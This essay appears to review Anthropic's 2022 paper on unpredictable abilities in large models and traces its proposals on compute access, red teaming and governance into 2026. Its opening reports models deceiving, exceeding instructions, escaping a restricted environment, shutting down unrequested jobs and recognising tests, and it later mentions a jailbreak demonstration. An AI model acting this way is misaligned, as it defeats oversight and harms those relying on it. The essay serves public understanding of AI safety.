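Developers now test for many more harms before release, and sometimes act on what they find. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) says the model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels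 GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

The case is evidence that developers can know about a model's faults before releasing it. But OpenAI already knew to look for deception and for models exceeding their instructions.

Claude Mythos Preview shows what such tests can miss. Anthropic put the model through a new 24-hour review before letting its staff use it widely to carry out tasks on its own. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, note that by Anthropic's account the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The company had been most concerned about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to test thoroughly in a short time. Early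 versions of the model broke out of a restricted environment and posted details of how they did it on public websites. On another occasion, they shut down more computing jobs than the user had asked. Nearly all the severe incidents involved versions earlier than the final one, which Anthropic describes as greatly improved.

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, a weakness of testing that the 2022 paper did not discuss. If so, even a very large set of test questions may not reveal how the model will behave in use. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview showed signs of recognising that it might be in a test, though its output did not mention this.

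Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview's misaligned actions as very low but higher than for earlier models. Misaligned actions are harmful things the model might do on its own initiative against its developers' wishes. The report also acknowledges errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and says this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

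Anthropic later published a broader report on its models in August. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher one. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

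Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The report's argument about misalignment starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at hiding harmful behaviour. A sudden jump in that skill could make the claim false before anyone noticed.

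## Why developers would deploy anyway, and what the paper proposed

One might expect a company to hold back a model when it can't say what the model will do. Anthropic's 2022 paper argues that companies will release such models anyway, for reasons that begin with scaling laws:

1. A developer can forecast how much better, on average, a bigger model will be.
2. That forecast makes a large investment less risky.
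3. Scientific interest and prestige give developers further reasons to build.
4. Nobody can forecast the particular harms.
5. Developers will therefore deploy models before they know what the models can do.

Companies usually fund speculative research without knowing the total cost or the return. A scaling law lets a company work out the cost of a model beforehand, and it can also estimate the return if a product improves smoothly as the model's loss falls. For example, a search company can't predict which queries a new model will answer better, but its revenue depends on the average improvement across all queries. A forecast can also give a company a reason not to spend, as in the film-recommendation experiment.

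Scientists want large models for research in fields such as medicine, education and law, and also use them to test new algorithms. A famous model also brings prestige, which helps a company hire scarce researchers and sell unrelated services, and a government may want one for national pride.

Unknown harms could just as well make a company cautious, so the conclusion that developers would deploy anyway also assumes that other people bear most of the harm or that a rival will release its own model first. The paper doesn't state this assumption, and a footnote sets aside the question of who receives the economic value. Developers do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI had already found that model's faults.

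### Barriers, and the rush after GPT-3

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also describes the barriers to developing and deploying these models. Around 2012, a graduate student could train AlexNet, then one of the larger AI models, on a desktop computer with two graphics chips for a few thousand dollars. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars and required engineers who could run a large cluster of machines. Developers knew of faults they could not reliably fix, such as racist remarks and invented facts, and had to expect to find more after release. There were also no agreed standards for deploying such models safely.

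Not all of these obstacles slow deployment. Cost is a much bigger barrier for universities than for large companies. The lack of standards makes a release riskier, but it also means no rule prevents one.

The main evidence for the incentives is how quickly other organisations followed OpenAI. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, appeared in May 2020. By January 2022, developers had announced nine more models of roughly that size or larger. Anthropic's policy memo plots these models on a timeline by country.

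| Model | Developer | Country | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-Gu | Huawei | China | 200 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | 204 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | 178 |
| FLAN | Google | US | 137 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | US | 530 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | 246 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | UK and US | 280 |
| Ernie 3.0 Titan | Baidu | China | 260 |
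| LaMDA | Google | US | 137 |

The list leaves out models made for code or images, and "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. It is good evidence that companies wanted to build large models and to be seen building them. It is weaker evidence about deployment, because a company can announce a model without releasing it. The paper cites other cases of harm from deployment, including Tay, a chatbot that produced hateful language after Microsoft released it without proper scrutiny.

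All nine came from companies. The largest language models that anyone could download for free at the time had between 6 and 20 billion parameters. Academics could use some larger models, but usually only by paying the company that controlled access.

Hernandez's analysis in the appendix traces this gap back further. The computing power used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade, doubling about every six and a half months, while academia's share of these experiments fell sharply.

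The exact share is uncertain because Hernandez worked from an incomplete collection of published results. He classified each result mainly by its first author's employer and counted anyone with both a university and a company post as industry, which raises industry's share. But he had no figures for the models that companies run privately for search, recommendations or self-driving cars, which lowers industry's share. Neither the classification nor the missing figures could plausibly explain the steep decline he found.

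### Computing power for universities

The paper first proposes narrowing this gap, so that people with no product to sell can study large models. It suggests "national research clouds", which would give academics free or heavily subsidised computing. The authors thought the cost modest by the standards of big science. Training a leading model cost between one and ten million dollars, while the Large Hadron Collider cost five billion to build. Universities and governments would also need money to keep engineers who could earn more in industry.

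One of the paper's examples was a planned US program, the National AI Research Resource. It began as a pilot in January 2024, with Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming a permanent part of the research infrastructure of the National Science Foundation (NSF). According to the NSF, it has supported more than 800 research projects. In September 2026 the NSF set up a center to run it. MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill earlier that year to establish the resource formally.

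So the proposal has largely come about in form, but not in scale. Bruch (2026) puts the award for the center at $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, which is about the 2022 paper's estimate of the cost of training a single leading model. The award understates what researchers receive, because it pays for coordination, training and user support, while agencies and companies supply the computers. Even so, hundreds of projects share the donated machines, and that is far from enough for a university laboratory to train its own frontier model.

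Before the pilot began, critics of public computing schemes had objected that a government renting machines from the big cloud companies strengthens the firms it hopes to counterbalance. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued against the planned NAIRR in 2021. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" cites that argument and says only that governments will need to examine the long-term effects. The question is still open, as Nvidia and Microsoft are among the pilot's partners.

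The other objection is that if more people have powerful computers, more people could build something dangerous, and more would have to coordinate to prevent it. The paper accepts this in a footnote but considers the added risk small, because the number of companies is growing anyway and academics have much less reason to deploy a model commercially. This overlooks academics who give models away, which lets other people use them whatever the academics' own motives. Later in 2022, a group linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing released GLM-130B, a model nearly as large as GPT-3, for anyone to download.

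### Finding faults before users do

Three more of the proposals concern testing. The paper proposed that developers share what they learn from red teaming, a practice borrowed from computer security in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red teaming would include fixed sets of difficult inputs, long conversations between testers and the model, and a plan for changing the model afterwards. The paper also called for developers to publish their methods and data. They might also offer prizes to outsiders who find repeatable ways to break a model, and in time specialist firms could sell red teaming as a service.

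Anthropic acted quickly on the paper's red teaming proposal, publishing *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which Ganguli co-wrote, in August 2022. Clark, who then led Anthropic's policy team, wrote in 2023 that red teaming was "shovel ready" for current systems and had a decent chance of helping with larger ones. He also demonstrated it to members of Congress by getting past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude model, so that it played along with a question about making rabies airborne.

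The paper also called for better evaluation tools, especially ones that search across many prompts for abilities nobody has listed. It suggested that research funders pay some people to build these tools and others to criticise them.

Clio, a later Anthropic tool, groups Claude conversations by topic so that staff can see what people use the model for without reading individual chats. Field (2025), in *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile for The Verge, reports that researchers used it to look for misuse and found a network of spam-producing bots that the company's automatic filters had missed. Clio can reveal a use that nobody predicted, but only after it has begun, and it doesn't show what people do outside the conversation. It also belongs to Anthropic, whereas the 2022 memo called for publicly available tools. Anthropic says it has since run a pilot that gave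 outside researchers some aggregate data on how people use Claude.

The paper's last testing proposal was to study abrupt jumps systematically, including how common they are, which tasks they affect and whether anything gives warning of them. It suggested looking for the cause inside models, which is known as interpretability research. Baherwani and colleagues took this approach in their 2026 work on attention heads, which explains some jumps in small models, but developers still lack a reliable warning sign for large ones.

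### Outside control of developers

The remaining proposal, on governance, is the broadest. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" recommends that companies try structures that give other people a say in whether to deploy a model. An oversight body might publicly censure a company that ignored its advice, or a company might give board seats to representatives of civil society or academia. The paper also recommends that companies agree on good practice, which governments could later turn into standards and laws, and that governments measure what deployed systems can do and support independent auditors.

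Anthropic now has an unusual structure of its own, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. By Anthropic's account, the Trust selects members of the company's board and advises its leaders, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who has led the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust were now a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elects most of the board.

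Like the 2022 proposal, the Trust is meant to give power to people who do not profit from the company, though this doesn't show that the proposal led to the Trust. The paper proposed directors who would represent outside groups. The trustees instead choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, and no university, union or charity can vote them out.

Members of Congress now want to go well beyond the monitoring the paper proposed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would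 put government evaluators inside AI companies.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models", by contrast, discussed measuring systems already in use and encouraging an "ecosystem" of auditors. It did not suggest that governments should be able to stop a release. If its argument about unforeseeable harm is right, that was a notable omission, because people monitoring a deployed system may notice harm only after it has begun. Requiring approval before release has a weakness too, because the regulator would rely on tests that can miss the same unforeseen abilities.

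Independent audits are closer to happening. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have required large developers to undergo them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to make audits mandatory, arguing that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. Congress has not yet required audits, but Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

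### From a paper to a policy programme

The September 2022 policy memo condensed the paper to two pages. It kept the scaling curve, the sudden jump, the timeline and all five proposals, but left out the experiments and the suggested routes.

Clark testified to the Senate commerce committee the same month. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2022), he cited the paper for the claim that models sometimes have abilities their developers did not anticipate, which are usually discovered when users try something new. His example was GPT-3, which outsiders found could do some basic programming. He repeated the 300,000-fold figure, supported the NAIRR and asked for more government work on testing. He disclosed in a footnote that an Anthropic model had written most of his conclusion.

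The hearing was about American leadership in computing, so Clark used some of the paper's evidence differently there. The paper treats the series of GPT-3-sized models from several countries as a sign that developers will build and deploy despite the risks. Clark's testimony uses the same models to show how fast China is catching up. That is a fair reading of the timeline, but it gives a government a reason to speed up development as well as to test more.

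Six months later, Clark wrote that he and Ganguli "basically co-wrote" the paper, and that the policy team spent much of its time explaining the paper's story to policymakers. He was replying to a reader who had asked why *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's 2023 strategy statement, hardly mentioned policy. He said the post was already long and he couldn't fit policy in elegantly.

*Core Views* does share one line of reasoning with the paper. It holds that good safety research needs close contact with the most advanced systems, because researchers who work on small models will miss any abilities that appear only in large ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, bases the safeguards a model must have on the dangerous abilities found in testing. Such a policy would be less necessary if developers could predict a model's abilities from its size.

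Ganguli built the research side. He was research director at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI when GPT-3 appeared, and he joined Anthropic after Clark, a friend, recruited him. At first he was the only member of his Societal Impacts team. In December 2025, Field counted nine people on the team, in a company of more than 2,000. They had studied election risks, discrimination, the persuasiveness of chatbots and the effect of AI on the economy.

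In March 2026 the team became part of the new Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads. The Institute also includes the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, and a group of economists. Lobbying and policy positions went to a separate department under Sarah Heck. In the Institute's agenda, published in May, Anthropic (2026) extends the argument of *Core Views* from safety to the study of AI's effects on society, and says the Institute's findings will increasingly inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

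### Describing a race from inside it

The paper presents competition between developers as the situation "we must start from". Anthropic, one of those developers, had no commercial product in 2022 but launched Claude the following year. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a public company worth a trillion dollars that is losing allies in the safety movement. The incentives that the 2022 paper attributes to developers in general now apply strongly to Anthropic.

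Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes up this point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). AI leaders say they can't stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. Soares doesn't know whether that justifies building the technology, but he is sure that anyone who makes this choice has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, is harsher. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build what it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that favor it. The three-sentence statement gives no evidence for these charges.

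The paper ends with ways to change developers' incentives, so it is less fatalistic than the criticism implies. But none of its five proposals is for developers to build more slowly or agree on limits with their rivals. Anthropic usually defends itself by saying that a company at the frontier can do better safety research and that policymakers in Washington will listen to it. The second argument depends on what the company asks policymakers to do.

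In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill has not helped the company's case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, finds it stronger in some respects and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would override so much state law. He also credits the company with taking bold stands, some at substantial cost, and with a relatively strong, though still inadequate, safety culture.

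A narrower worry is that the Societal Impacts team studies the products that pay its members' salaries. Field reports that the team's work needs the company's approval, and that press officers stayed with her throughout her visit and would not let her see or photograph the team's desks. Ganguli told her that he had never lacked support from the leadership in four years, and that the team's job was to publish "inconvenient truths". The team had published some, including that the spam filters had failed and that people were using Claude to write explicit pornography.

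Those publications show that Anthropic tolerates some embarrassment. They also did the company fairly little harm, since it could fix the filters. A finding that threatened a major product or a release date would be a better test, but outsiders couldn't know if the company had held one back.
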